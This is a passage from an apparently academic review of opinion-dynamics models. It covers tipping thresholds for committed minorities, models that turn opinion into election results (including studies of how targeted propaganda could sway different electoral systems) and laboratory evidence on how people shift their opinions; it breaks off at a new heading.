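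z³ − (2 − p/2)·z + 1 + p/2 = 0

This equation has positive solutions only if p is at most 0.0979, so the tipping threshold is just under 10%. At the threshold, 65% of the population still support only B and 16% hold both options, but slightly above it, B disappears.

In a finite population, chance eventually brings everyone to A even below the threshold. But the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so in a large electorate it would practically never happen. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

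Xie and colleagues cite the American civil-rights movement as a precedent because it began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support, since the 10% in the model are people who can never change their minds and who start with no allies.

### Copying one person at a time

In the voter model, which has the simplest rule, a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of another randomly chosen agent. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) added committed agents on both sides, with shares a and b of the population.

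On average, the uncommitted agents end up supporting A in the same proportion as the population they copy. If that proportion is x, then x = a + (1 − a − b)·x, and so

x = a/(a + b)

With 2% committed to A and 8% to B, A ends with 20% of the vote, and each uncommitted agent has a one-in-five chance of supporting A. In the earlier case of averaging with unlimited reach, 0.2 was instead the opinion that all moderates shared, and they all voted left.

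If only A has committed agents, everyone eventually adopts A, however few those agents are, so there is no tipping threshold. With 1% of agents committed, the remaining support for B halves about every 69 units of time. With 0.1% committed, halving takes ten times as long. In one unit of time, each agent gets one chance to copy on average.

In a finite population, the vote share also fluctuates around this average, by an amount that depends on the number of committed agents but not on the population size. With 100 committed agents on each side, the typical deviation from 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, whether the population is 10,000 or 10 million. Mobilia and colleagues plotted such fluctuations next to US presidential results from 1876 to 2004, in which the winner's share ranged from about 48% to 61%. The similarity shows that a few committed agents can prevent consensus in the model,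 but many other processes would also produce fluctuations around 50%.

### Why the thresholds differ

The three rules differ in how much contact with A converts a supporter of B. In the voter model, one A supporter is enough. In Galam's groups of three, two A supporters must be present at once. In the binary agreement model, the B supporter must encounter A twice without encountering B in between.

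Suppose that 10% of the population support A. Under the voter rule, a B supporter copies an A supporter with probability 0.1, and an uncommitted A supporter copies a B supporter with probability 0.9. Because there are nine times as many B supporters, A's gains and losses would cancel if nobody were committed. Committed A supporters never switch, so even a few of them make A's support grow. In groups of three, the corresponding probabilities are 0.01 and 0.81. A small minority then loses supporters much faster than it gains them, and it can grow only if enough of its members are committed.

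The binary agreement model has a lower threshold than the model with groups of three, partly because its mixed agents help spread A. They name A half the time they speak, and both speakers and listeners can change opinion. If mixed agents only listen and only listeners change opinion, the threshold rises from 9.8% to 13.4%.

Volovik and Redner (2011), in *Dynamics of Confident Voting*, similarly restore some of the lost gradation to the voter model by making each agent either confident or unsure. Meeting an opponent makes a confident agent unsure, and only an unsure agent switches. In a large mixed population, the side with a slight initial lead then wins, whereas in the ordinary voter model a side that starts with 51% has only a 51% chance of winning.

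Whether a tipping threshold exists therefore depends on how people respond to the share of their contacts who disagree with them. Starnini and colleagues describe a family of models in which the chance of switching is proportional to x^q, where x is that share. If q is above 1, the majority gains, and if q is below 1, the minority does. The psychologist Bibb Latané concluded from data that q is below 1 in a number of situations, which would rule out a threshold of this kind. Conformity experiments suggest the opposite, since unanimous groups influenced people far more than divided ones.

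### When both sides have committed agents

Galam and Jacobs also solved the case in which a share b is committed to B, which adds the term −b·p² to the formula for groups of three. If both sides have the same committed share and it is below 25%, the initial majority wins but cannot win everyone. With 15% committed on each side, it ends with 82% support. If the committed share on each side is above 25%, support always settles at 50:50, whichever side led at the start. This 25% threshold is unrelated to the roughly 25% at which laboratory groups have tipped.

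In *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern for the binary agreement model, with a limit of √10 − 3, or about 16.2%, on each side. Solving both sets of equations gives the share of agents committed to A that guarantees A will take over the majority, even if every uncommitted agent starts with B.

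| Committed to B | Needed for A, groups of three | Needed for A, binary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 22.2% | no tipping |

As B's committed share grows, A needs a larger committed share of its own, but a smaller surplus over B. In groups of three, when B's committed share is 15%, a surplus of 5.5 percentage points is enough. Even a surplus below that lowers the starting support A needs. With 17% committed to A and 15% to B, A wins from a starting support of 47%, though from 48% it takes eight rounds to reach a majority.

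Xie and colleagues illustrated the effect on a random network of 200 agents with an average of six contacts each. With 10% committed on each side, B still had its majority after 2,500 time steps. When A's committed share was raised to 12.5%, the network switched to A within 250 steps. This share is slightly below the 12.9% threshold in the table, but thresholds tend to be lower on sparse networks.

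Once B's committed share is above the limit, extra commitment to A increases A's support gradually, without a sudden reversal. Strong commitment on both sides thus makes two-option elections closer and their results easier to predict from the numbers of committed agents, as in the voter model.

### Ties that go to one side

Unequal confidence thresholds have no direct equivalent in these models, but a population can still lean towards one option. In groups of even size, the lean can decide ties. Galam (2024), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, assumes that tied groups choose A with probability k because of prejudices their members share without noticing. For groups of four, the rule is

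p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6k·p²(1 − p)²

When k = 0.5, the tipping point for initial support is 50%. If all ties go to A, it falls to about 23%, and if all go to B, it rises to about 77%. With ties going to A, a starting share of 30% grows to 35%, 43% and then 58%, so A has a majority after three rounds without any committed agents. With a milder prejudice of k = 0.6, A needs about 43% initial support.

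*Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics* (2019) also treats ties that go to the status quo as social inertia. Under that rule, a reform debated in groups of four would need 77% support at the start to win.

Prejudice has no effect in groups of three, because they cannot tie. In groups of two, every disagreement is a tie, so the option that prejudice favours wins from any starting share above zero. Since real conversations vary in size, the 23% and 77% figures are best read as extremes.

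Galam then adds contrarians, who take the opposite side once the group has decided. In groups of four, if all ties go to one option, about 5.5% contrarians are enough to remove the tipping point. Prejudice then determines the winner, and the final result is the same whatever the starting support. At k = 0.8 with 10% contrarians, A always ends with 89% support. Galam concludes that debates rarely preserve the initial majority, because most combinations of prejudice and contrarians have a single outcome. But this conclusion treats every combination as equally likely, including those in which more than half the population are contrarians.

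### Groups that reverse together

Muslim, NQZ and colleagues (2026) study another kind of bias toward one option in *Interaction size and dissent tolerance in majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal*. Groups usually follow their majority, but a unanimous or nearly unanimous group sometimes switches entirely to the other option. The probability of switching can differ between the two directions. Muslim and colleagues suggest that this might represent a counter-narrative or an institution's intervention.

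The effect is easiest to work out for groups of three in which only unanimous B groups reverse, with probability e. Support for A then stops changing at 1 or where

(2 + e)·c² − (1 + 2e)·c + e = 0

Here c is the share supporting A. If e is 0.10, A needs 47% support at the start to win everyone over. Above e = 0.25, the equation has no solutions, and A wins whatever its initial share. The result resembles Galam's 17% threshold, except that nobody is committed and the bias lies in how groups react to their own agreement.

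The effect depends on how often unanimous groups occur. In an evenly split population, a quarter of groups of three are unanimous, but only a sixteenth of groups of five. With groups of five, B keeps a stable majority even if every unanimous B group reverses. If B groups with one dissenter can also reverse, a reversal probability of about 27% is enough to eliminate that stable majority.

Reversal favours neither option if it is equally likely in both directions. In groups of three, a reversal probability above one third holds the population at 50:50. Muslim and colleagues say that the permitted number of dissenters is not a psychological quantity that can be measured directly, so these probabilities cannot yet be compared with data.

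### Contradictory messages and a committed 5%

dos Santos (2026), in *Engineering Polarization*, asks what happens to people between the two camps when the media send contradictory messages. The population consists of liberals, conservatives and moderates, plus 5% committed liberals, and everyone else starts out conservative. Partisans who hear the other side become moderates, and moderates who hear a partisan join that side. Media messages also turn partisans of both sides into moderates at a rate u. The equations come from a 2012 model by Marvel and co-workers.

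Without the media, the committed liberals would need to make up 13.4% of the population to tip it. As media pressure towards the centre (u) rises, 5% becomes enough. Solving the equations at u = 0.325 shows the conservatives falling from 42% to zero, the moderates falling from 45% to 30%, and the liberals, including the committed, rising from 13% to 70%. Pressure towards the centre that looks neutral helps the side with committed agents, because only those agents are immune to it.

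dos Santos represents contradictory messages as random fluctuations in u and assumes that conservatives react to them more strongly. The fluctuations act like an additional push towards the centre of σ²/2, where σ is a group's sensitivity. In simulations with σ = 0.6 for liberals and 0.25 for conservatives, the moderates survived. With 0.75 for conservatives, the conservatives died out and the most likely share of moderates was zero. dos Santos explains that moderates arise when liberals and conservatives meet, so they cannot outlast either side.

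There are several reasons to doubt this result. In the model, the media turn liberals into moderates whether or not any conservatives remain, and in the averaged equations a sizeable group of moderates is still present after the conservatives have gone. The push from the σ²/2 term also depends on the mathematical convention used for random rates. It arises under the Itô convention, which the simulation method in effect uses, but not under the Stratonovich convention, which dos Santos adopts.

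The assumption about conservatives rests on studies of brain structure and of reactions to threatening images, sudden noises and laboratory tasks, none of which measured how people respond to contradictory news. Since the unequal sensitivity determines which side disappears, the model is not a good reason to expect contradictory media to favour liberals in a real election. The earlier finding, that equal pressure on both sides can lower the tipping threshold for the side with committed agents, is more reliable.

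### Mixing, time and fixed commitment

All the thresholds above assume that anyone can meet anyone. On random networks with few contacts, Xie and colleagues found a slightly lower threshold than in a fully mixed population, so sparse contact alone doesn't protect a majority. Who the committed agents are and how the network divides into communities matter more. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models people who differ in how much they communicate. Overturning the existing consensus took about a tenth as many committed agents when they were highly communicative as when they were chosen at random. Partisan communities made the consensus harder to overturn.

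The assumption that only one side is committed matters at least as much in politics. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) draws on the finding that a committed minority above a critical size can overturn a social convention. But Xie and colleagues suggest that American disagreement about human-caused climate change may be a deadlock between two committed groups. If so, the 10% threshold for a single committed group does not apply, and how much one group outnumbers the other matters more.

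The thresholds also apply only when time is unlimited. In groups of three, raising the committed share from 18% to 20% more than halves the time to a majority, although the minority is certain to win eventually at either share.

Most of the models treat the number of committed agents as given. In *Dynamical Galam model*, Cheon and Galam (2018) instead let local discussions turn ordinary agents into committed ones and back. The committed share then depends on the debate, so a share measured before a campaign may no longer hold at its end.

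## Models that turn opinions into election results

An election result depends on how many voters are on each side of a dividing line, so a shift in opinion changes the result only if enough voters were already near the line. Suppose two candidates stand at 0.2 and 0.8 and everyone votes for the nearer one, which puts the line at 0.5. If opinions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 42% of voters are above the line and the left wins. If everyone then moves right by 0.03, about 54% are above it and the right wins.

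In an electorate split 52 to 48 into tight camps at 0.2 and 0.8, the same shift moves the camps to 0.23 and 0.83 and changes no votes. The left-wing camp would have to move ten times as far before any of its members voted differently.

A small shift changes the vote by roughly the size of the shift times the density of voters at the line. For a normal distribution centred near the line, a shift of 0.01 changes the vote by about four percentage points if the standard deviation is 0.10, and two if it is 0.20. A population in consensus is the extreme case. In the 2%-against-8% example, a move of 0.011 by the moderates decided the election.

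The vote rule can include abstention. If everyone within 0.05 of the line in the first electorate abstains, turnout is about 62%, and the shift raises the right's share of the votes cast from 39% to 56%. The winner changes, as it does without abstention. A move by a candidate can matter more because it also moves the line. After the shift, the left-wing candidate can regain the lead by moving from 0.20 to just above 0.22, which puts the line past the new mean of 0.51.

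### Voters with an opinion of their own

Most bounded-confidence models end with a few clusters of identical opinions, which no real electorate resembles. Givi, Delabays and colleagues (2024), in *On the robustness of democratic electoral processes to computational propaganda*, avoid this by giving each voter a natural opinion, the one the voter would hold in isolation. Voters take into account everyone whose natural opinion is within a confidence threshold of their own, and the threshold is the same on both sides. Each voter settles at

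final opinion = ½ × own natural opinion + ½ × average final opinion of the people taken into account

The threshold applies to natural opinions, so the network of influence never changes. Two groups therefore cannot lose contact during the debate, as they can under the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

If the threshold is so large that everyone listens to everyone, discussion moves each voter's opinion toward the average natural opinion and leaves the average unchanged. This enlarges the majority of whichever side the average favours. In the electorate with a mean of 0.48, a voter ends on the right only if their natural opinion is above 0.52, so discussion cuts the right's share from 42% to 34%. If all natural opinions shift right by 0.03, the right gets 58% with discussion and 54% without it.

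The model represents outside influence, such as propaganda spread by automated accounts, as a push on the natural opinions of selected voters. The influence favors the runner-up and starts with the voters nearest the line. The effort is the proportion of voters it must influence to change the winner. In the example, the effort is about 8% without discussion and 14% when everyone listens to everyone, because the pushes must then overcome a larger majority.

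Givi and colleagues simulated close contests between two parties with 2,001 voters. The effort an outsider needed to change the result rose with the confidence threshold and fell as the electorate became more polarised. In a 52-to-48 split, an outsider who can pick targets needs to convert only a little over 2% of voters. In a polarised electorate, the few voters near the line also have few people within their threshold, so fewer people hold them in place. The finding may seem to conflict with the example of the two tight camps, which a general shift left unchanged, but here the outsider can target the voters near the line.

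In simulations with six parties ordered from left to right, it took much more effort to make an extremist runner-up win than a moderate one. Influence is mutual in this model, so as moderates move towards an extreme party, its supporters move towards them. When the threshold was large, the centrist parties won every time. The extremists in this model are as open to influence as everyone else, so the result does not contradict simulations in which a few committed extremists, who do not move, win over a population.

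### The check against US House elections

Givi and colleagues compared their model with the US House elections from 2012 to 2020, the full set between two nationwide redrawings of the districts. They counted how often each of the 435 districts changed party, and 78 did so at least once. They then simulated every district with 501 voters and a partisan lean based on real results. They recorded how often an outside influence changed the winner when it could reach up to a fixed share of the voters, which they varied from 0.25% to 20%.

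The simulated and historical figures had a correlation of 0.65, so the simulation accounts for about two fifths of the variation between districts. This is a weaker test than the "solid validation" Givi and colleagues call it, because the simulation starts from real results. Districts with narrow margins flip easily in the model, however its voters influence one another, and also tend to change hands in reality. Past margins alone might predict the changes as well. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether voters have a confidence threshold or give their own opinion half the weight.

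### Which electoral systems are easiest to sway

Givi and colleagues used the same model to compare three ways of turning votes into seats. They generated 1,500 imaginary countries of 16 to 20 states, and in each state one party led by at most 10 percentage points. Proportional representation divided each state's 3 to 15 seats according to the votes, while winner-takes-all gave them all to the leading party. In the third system, each state elected a single representative.

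Proportional representation required the most effort to overturn in about 65% of the countries, winner-takes-all in about 25%, and the single-representative system in fewer than 10%. Individual seats are easy to gain under proportional representation, but an outsider needs many of them for a majority. The single-representative parliaments had only 16 to 20 seats, so their small size may explain part of their weakness.

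With six parties, proportional representation again came first most often. A ranked-choice version of it came first in 20–25% of cases but last in about 30%, apparently because an outsider can often exploit voters' second preferences.

Raducha, Klamut and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of democratic electoral systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that has no opinion scale. The model extends the voter model from the previous section to several parties. At each update, a voter usually copies a contact but, with a small probability called the noise rate, picks a party at random instead. The standard simulation has 10,000 voters, three parties and 100 districts with five seats each. Both electoral systems fill the same 500 seats, so the size of the parliament cannot explain the difference between them.

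Without outside influence, each party won an average of a third of the seats under both proportional representation and plurality voting, where the leading party takes the whole district. The standard deviation of the seat share was 8.5 percentage points under proportional representation and 17 under plurality voting. Raducha and colleagues then made 26 of the 10,000 voters committed supporters of one party, which raised its average share to 60% of the seats under proportional representation and 85% under plurality voting. When they instead biased the random choices towards one party, to represent one-sided media, its share was 56% and 77%, respectively.

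It may seem surprising that 0.26% of voters could have so much influence. In a fully mixed population, a party with a share z of committed voters, competing with n − 1 others under a noise rate ε, averages about

(z + ε/n) / (z + ε)

of the vote. The noise rate was 0.5%, which gives 56%. Random choices act like a committed group divided equally among the parties, and this group was only twice as large as the real one. If the noise rate were 5%, the same 26 voters would raise their party's share only from 33% to 37%. Raducha and colleagues also found that more noise weakens committed voters. The comparison between electoral systems survived every noise rate they tried, but the figure of 0.26% should not be read as an estimate for any country.

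They also applied the model to Poland and India. The districts, their relative sizes and their numbers of seats are real, and data on commuting distances determine how links between voters become less common with distance. The parties' initial support is invented, since they all start equal.

In the Polish simulation, with 0.22% of voters committed to one party, that party won 61% of the seats under the most vulnerable proportional system and 83% under the least vulnerable plurality system, a difference of about 100 of the 460 seats. In the Indian simulation, with 0.34% committed, replacing the existing 542 single-seat districts with 132 proportional ones reduced the party's share only from 82% to 74%. The difference was smaller because districts with about four seats each cannot divide them very proportionally.

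Raducha and colleagues did not compare any of these results with real votes. They justify their choice of model by citing earlier studies in which it reproduced how vote shares vary and how similar they are in neighbouring areas.

In both studies, proportional representation limits the extra seats a party gains from a small lead in votes. It does nothing to prevent the shift in opinion itself. It can also give a committed minority some seats even if the minority persuades nobody.

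### Discussion that reverses a result

More discussion can change the winner even without outside influence. In Pilyugin and Campi (2018), *A dynamical model of opinion formation in voting processes under bounded confidence*, opinions run from −1 to 1, and an agent's vote depends on the sign of its final opinion. In each round, an agent averages all opinions within its threshold, including its own, and adds a fixed fraction h of that average to its opinion. An opinion that would pass −1 or 1 stops at that limit. An agent with nobody else within its threshold therefore becomes more extreme, and nearly every population ends up with each member at either −1 or 1.

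Suppose three voters are at −0.05, two are at 0.40, and h is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the groups ignore each other and move to opposite ends, so the left wins three to two. If the threshold is raised to 0.5, all five hear one another. Their average is 0.13, because the two right-wing voters hold much stronger opinions, and after one round all five are on the right, which wins unanimously. Pilyugin and Campi proved that opinions always settle if the threshold is at most 0.5. They report similar reversals in numerical examples but used no election data.

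### Swing voters

Buzás and Szilva (2025), in *The charm of independent voters*, studied voters who are more open than the rest. They used the pairwise rule with 1,000 agents whose opinions lay on the scale from 0 to 1. Most had a threshold of 0.15, and 200 open-minded agents had a threshold of 0.30. The initial opinions formed two overlapping humps centred on 0.3 and 0.7.

The ordinary agents formed two main parties and smaller groups further out. The open-minded agents were still moving after 100 million steps. In one run they scattered between the main parties, and in another run with the same settings they mostly sided with the parties or moved slightly beyond them.

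Open-minded agents can keep switching sides because they listen to both parties, while the parties do not listen to each other. If the parties are at 0.3 and 0.7, an open-minded agent at 0.50 moves to 0.54 after meeting a right-wing agent. If it then meets a left-wing agent, it moves to about 0.49, on the left, so its vote depends on its latest conversation.

Buzás and Szilva suggest that this could explain the alternating results of US elections between 2016 and 2025. But if such voters switch independently, their switches largely cancel out, as in the earlier model of very open moderates. With 200 open-minded voters out of 1,000, chance would typically move a party's share by about 0.7 percentage points. With 20 million out of 100 million, it would move the share by only about 0.002 points. Larger swings need something that moves many of these voters in the same direction, which the model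 does not include. Buzás and Szilva also did not count votes or fit the model to voting data.

*Emergence, Evolution and Manipulation of Swing Voters in Presidential Election* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models campaigns as a force that acts on all voters. Each voter has an opinion of party A and an opinion of party B, both between 0 and 1, and can like or dislike both parties. Voters whose two opinions differ by at most 0.2 abstain, and everyone else votes for the party they prefer. Voters are influenced by contacts whose opinions are within a threshold of their own, usually 0.2, but keep some attachment to their initial views. Committed supporters of one party ignore those of the other, while swing voters listen to both.

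Campaigns add what Liu and colleagues call antagonism, a pressure to see politics as "us versus them". It pushes each voter's two opinions towards a sum of 1, so that liking one party means disliking the other. With antagonism at 0.5, a voter with opinions of 0.8 and 0.7 moves to 0.63 and 0.53. The formula always preserves the difference between the two opinions, here 0.1, so antagonism by itself never turns an abstainer into a voter. It works indirectly, by tying everyone's two opinions together, so that voters who are close in one are also close in the other and listen to the same people about both parties.

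As antagonism rose in the simulations, fewer voters abstained. Neither party gained an advantage when their campaigns were equally harsh. The harsher campaign usually won more votes, but this could reverse if both were very harsh. In one such run, antagonism was 0.6 among voters leaning to party A and 0.9 among those leaning to party B, and party A won. Party B's leaners quickly became firm supporters, which left few people to draw in undecided voters, while party A's leaners kept talking to undecided voters. The reversal became rarer as voters held more firmly to their initial views.

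Liu and colleagues then ran the model on a network of 1,981 Twitter accounts that had retweeted one another's posts about vaccines in November 2020. They set each account's initial opinion according to its partisan community, and the reversal appeared again, over an even wider range of settings. The opinions and votes were simulated, and most of that month came after the presidential election on 3 November. The result shows that the reversal can occur on a realistic network, but not whether it has ever happened in an election.

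### Radical parties and lasting change

Omelchenko leaves individual opinions out altogether and models the shares of the electorate that support radical parties on each side. Omelchenko (2026), in *Crisis, Disengagement, and Structural Realignment*, asks when a surge of support after a crisis fades and when it lasts. In the simplest version, both radical sides have the same rates, and their combined share S changes as

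dS/dt = S·(β(1 − S) − μ)

Here β is the rate at which radical parties recruit mainstream voters, including those who join one radical side in reaction to the other, and μ is the rate at which radical voters return to the mainstream. If β is at most μ, radical support dies out. If β is larger, any support above zero grows or shrinks towards 1 − μ/β. Galam's threshold for committed agents is a minority size, but this one depends only on the two rates, so the minority's initial size doesn't affect its final size.

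A crisis can also make mainstream voters withdraw from politics for a time, and radical parties may recruit them more easily than they recruit active voters. If these parties recruit withdrawn voters at a rate δ, their support initially grows only if more than (μ − β)/(δ − β) of the mainstream withdraws. With β = 0.18, μ = 0.22 and δ = 0.5, this threshold is one in eight. The surge always fades if the rates stay the same. A lasting rise requires a permanent change in β or μ, which could result from several crises that each have too small an effect on their own.

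Omelchenko illustrates this with the German federal elections of 2013 to 2025, counting the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the left-wing Die Linke as the radical parties.

| Election | AfD, share of party-list votes | AfD and Die Linke, share of all eligible voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| 2017 | 12.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| 2021 | 10.3% | 11.6% | 23.4% |
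| 2025 | 20.8% | 24.4% | 17.5% |

In this reading, the 2015 migration crisis raised β from 0.18 to 0.249, and the energy and cost-of-living crisis of 2022 raised it to 0.291. With μ = 0.22, the long-run radical share is 0 before 2015, 11.65% after the first crisis and 24.4% after the second. The 2017 peak would be a temporary surge above the 11.65% level.

Omelchenko chose the two later values of β to reproduce the 2021 and 2025 results, and says that the agreement does not test the model. The model's starting point does not match the data, because the two parties already had 9.5% in 2013. In the three years after 2022, the formula raises radical support from 11.65% to only about 13% if the rates are per year, but to about 22% if they are per month. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether the former non-voters who voted in 2025 were the people who voted for radical parties.

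### When the candidates move too

In the models so far, voters' opinions change but parties' positions are fixed. *Candidate Voter Dynamics* (Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein, 2025) lets both move. Its voters follow a continuous version of the Hegselmann-Krause rule, in which influence fades steadily to zero at a distance ν. Each voter supports the nearer of two candidates and, at distance d from that candidate, votes with probability exp(−d²/(2γ²)), where γ measures loyalty. At a distance of 1, 61% of voters turn out if γ = 1 and 14% if γ = 0.5. Each candidate continuously moves in the direction that would gain votes.

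The electorate's opinions start with a single peak, which splits into camps if ν is small. When voters were very loyal, the two candidates quickly converged. When voters were less loyal, the candidates approached each other, then moved apart again as the electorate polarised. Greater openness among voters could also drive the candidates apart, because it eventually left a somewhat larger centrist camp, and the left-wing candidate adjusted to that camp while keeping left-wing voters.

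Small changes in loyalty, openness or the speed at which a candidate adapts could make the candidates' eventual positions jump from one pattern to the other. On any fixed date, though, the positions vary smoothly with the settings, so an election held then might show a steep change but not a true jump. In the simulations with three candidates, too, the candidates did not always come together or stay together.

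Borgers and colleagues speculate that sudden changes in winning strategies made some Americans receptive to claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They present their simulations as examples, do not show overall how the outcome depends on the settings, and use no data on voters or candidates.

### Extreme candidates without a shift in opinion

*Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026) gives a strategic explanation of how candidates can become more extreme without extremists shifting voters' opinions, which never change in the model. Two candidates from each party choose positions on a line, compete in a primary, and cannot change position before the general election. Voters support the nearest candidate, and their chance of voting falls with distance. The main example has seven positions, from −3 to 3, and turnout falls by a quarter with each step, so 56% of voters two steps away vote.

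If both left-wing candidates are at −2 and both right-wing candidates are at 2, each of the four has a one-in-four chance of winning the general election. If one left-wing candidate then moves to −1, and each position has the same number of voters, the two left-wing candidates divide the primary voters as follows.

| Candidate | Voters who support the candidate in the primary | Votes, in units of one position |
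|---|---|---|
| stays at −2 | those at −3 and −2 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |
| moves to −1 | those at −1 and 0 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |

If one candidate in a party moderates, the primary is a tie, and that candidate would be certain to win the general election if nominated. Moderating therefore raises the candidate's chance of winning to one in two, so the extreme positions do not last. But if there are very slightly more voters at the ends than in the centre (99.93 at each end for every 99.90 in the centre, in Welch's example), the candidate who stays at −2 wins the primary. No candidate then gains by moderating alone, though both candidates of a party would gain by moderating together. Welch calls this the primary trap.

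The trap holds only while the other party is also extreme, since an extreme nominee would lose to a moderate one. In an example with strongly polarised voters on both sides, reducing polarisation on the right by about 1% made the positions at −2 and 2 unsustainable. The only positions that remained stable had both left-wing candidates at +1, to the right of the centre. This collapse requires that right-wing voters can take part in the primaries, so it cannot occur with closed primaries and fixed party registration.

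Moderate positions can also be stable with the same voters, so the model allows extreme candidates but does not predict them. Welch did not estimate its two parameters, voter polarisation and the decline of turnout with distance, although survey and turnout data could supply them. Welch cites research by Morris Fiorina and co-workers, who found that Congress polarised far more than the public, and by Alan Abramowitz, who found that politically engaged Americans did polarise. Welch also cites two less favourable studies, which found that direct primaries had little effect on polarisation or even reduced it. Welch replies that the trap arises only if voters are polarised enough and their turnout depends strongly on distance.

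The model produces extreme candidates even though its voters never change their minds, so politicians' positions are poor evidence of whether public opinion has drifted.

### Extremists, unequal confidence and real votes

None of these electoral models combines committed extremists, a confidence threshold that differs between left and right, and real votes.

| Model | Committed or extreme agents | Unequal left and right thresholds | Real data |
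|---|---|---|---|
| Givi and colleagues | extreme parties, but no committed voters | no | House results, used as input and as a check |
| Raducha and colleagues | committed voters | no thresholds | districts, seats and commuting |
| Pilyugin and Campi | none at the start | no | none |
| Buzás and Szilva | none | no, but some agents are more open | none |
| Liu and colleagues | firm party supporters | no | a retweet network |
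| Omelchenko | radical parties | no thresholds | German results, matched by choice of parameters |
| Borgers and colleagues | none | no | none |
| Welch | extreme candidates | no thresholds | none |

The rule of Givi and colleagues is simple enough to add the two missing parts by hand. In this example, 2% are committed at 1 and 8% at 0, as before, and the moderates' natural opinions are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The moderates all listen to one another, and everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates at 0 and 1.

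| Extremists the moderates take into account | Moderates' mean opinion | Right's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 47% |
| both groups | 0.473 | 28% |
| only the 2% on the right | 0.511 | 55% |

The smaller minority still wins if the moderates ignore the larger one. But the moderates' mean moves by only 0.011, whereas without natural opinions it would move to 1. This small shift changes the election result because so many moderates are close to the voting line. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the right would get about 51%. If most moderates were in two groups far from the line, the extremists would change hardly any votes.

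## Experiments on influence and on committed minorities

In the last example of the section on electoral models, a committed 2% beat a committed 8% because the moderates took account of the 2% and ignored the 8%. Experimenters can test whether people behave like this by showing someone another person's opinion and recording how far their own opinion moves.

### Influence at a distance

Bounded-confidence models predict that the shift in opinion grows with the gap between two opinions, then drops to zero at the threshold. The idea predates the models. In 1961 the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that people have a latitude of acceptance around their own view, followed by a latitude of non-commitment, where messages have no effect, and then a latitude of rejection, where a message may push them away. Early persuasion experiments found that opinion change grew in proportion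 to the gap. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, later ones found that it peaks at some distance and then declines.

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, ran two laboratory studies at the University of Groningen to separate these possibilities. In the first, 89 sociology students rated 31 issues from 0 to 100, saw another student's rating of one issue, and rated that issue again. Each student did this several times, for a total of 617 exchanges. In the second, 100 students interacted in pairs by computer, for a total of 850 exchanges. The table compares how far the fitted curves imply people shift towards the other person with how far they shift in an ordinary pairwise model with a threshold of 30.

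| Gap between the two opinions | Pairwise model, μ = 0.5 | First study | Second study, control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| 75 | 0 | 16.1 | 12.8 |

People changed their opinions most when they disagreed most with the source, which is the opposite of what would happen with a confidence cut-off. The small negative value arises partly because any movement by someone who already agrees with the source must be away from it.

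Individuals may have thresholds that don't show up in an average, and in the second study's control condition 58% of the responses did not change at all after the first exchange. But most people's thresholds would have to be very wide, because the observed average shifts kept growing with the gap. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone whose threshold was at least as wide as the gap moved halfway, the average shift would peak at 12.5 for a gap of 50 and fall to 9.4 for a gap of 75.

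Measurement error is a more serious problem. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and someone whose first rating was by chance unusually far from the other person's will tend to give a closer one the second time. This produces larger shifts at larger distances even if nobody has any influence. Everyone in these studies saw another person's opinion, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the movement is due to measurement error.

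Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, also found a linear effect. When people guessed repeatedly at factual questions, their guesses moved in proportion to their distance from the group's average. Mäs, in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, reports the same pattern for opinions in an online experiment.

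Two studies point the other way. Moussaïd and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, found that influence was strongest at intermediate distances and diminished gradually when answers were very far apart. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, used political questions. They recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics and showed them short posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. On a scale of length 1, their fitted curve is

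shift towards the post = gap × (0.209 − 0.259 × gap)

The shift is largest, at 0.04, when the gap is 0.4. Beyond a gap of about 0.8, people move away from the post. The evidence for this pattern is weak. Answers changed by 0.13 on average, in one direction or the other, so the systematic effect is small compared with the ordinary variation. A version of the model without any effect of distance also predicted the answers just as well.

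In their second study, 272 people read posts written by participants in the first, labelled with the writer's party. Influence depended on how ideologically close readers believed the writer was. In a survey experiment on wealth redistribution, reviewed by Starnini and colleagues, people also converged more with peers they felt close to. Perceived closeness may therefore matter more than distance on the issue itself, but the shifts in the table above come from participants who knew only the other person's opinion on that issue.

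None of these experiments found a sharp threshold. The fitted curves can be applied to the earlier example, with moderates at 0.5, 8% committed at 0 and 2% committed at 1. If influence grows in proportion to distance, the moderates settle at 0.2. If it follows the curve from the Facebook study, the 2% have lost their influence by the time the moderates reach 0.2, and the moderates continue to 0. The 2% lose in both cases, and can win only if moderates discount the left much more than the right at the same distance.

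### Who moves least

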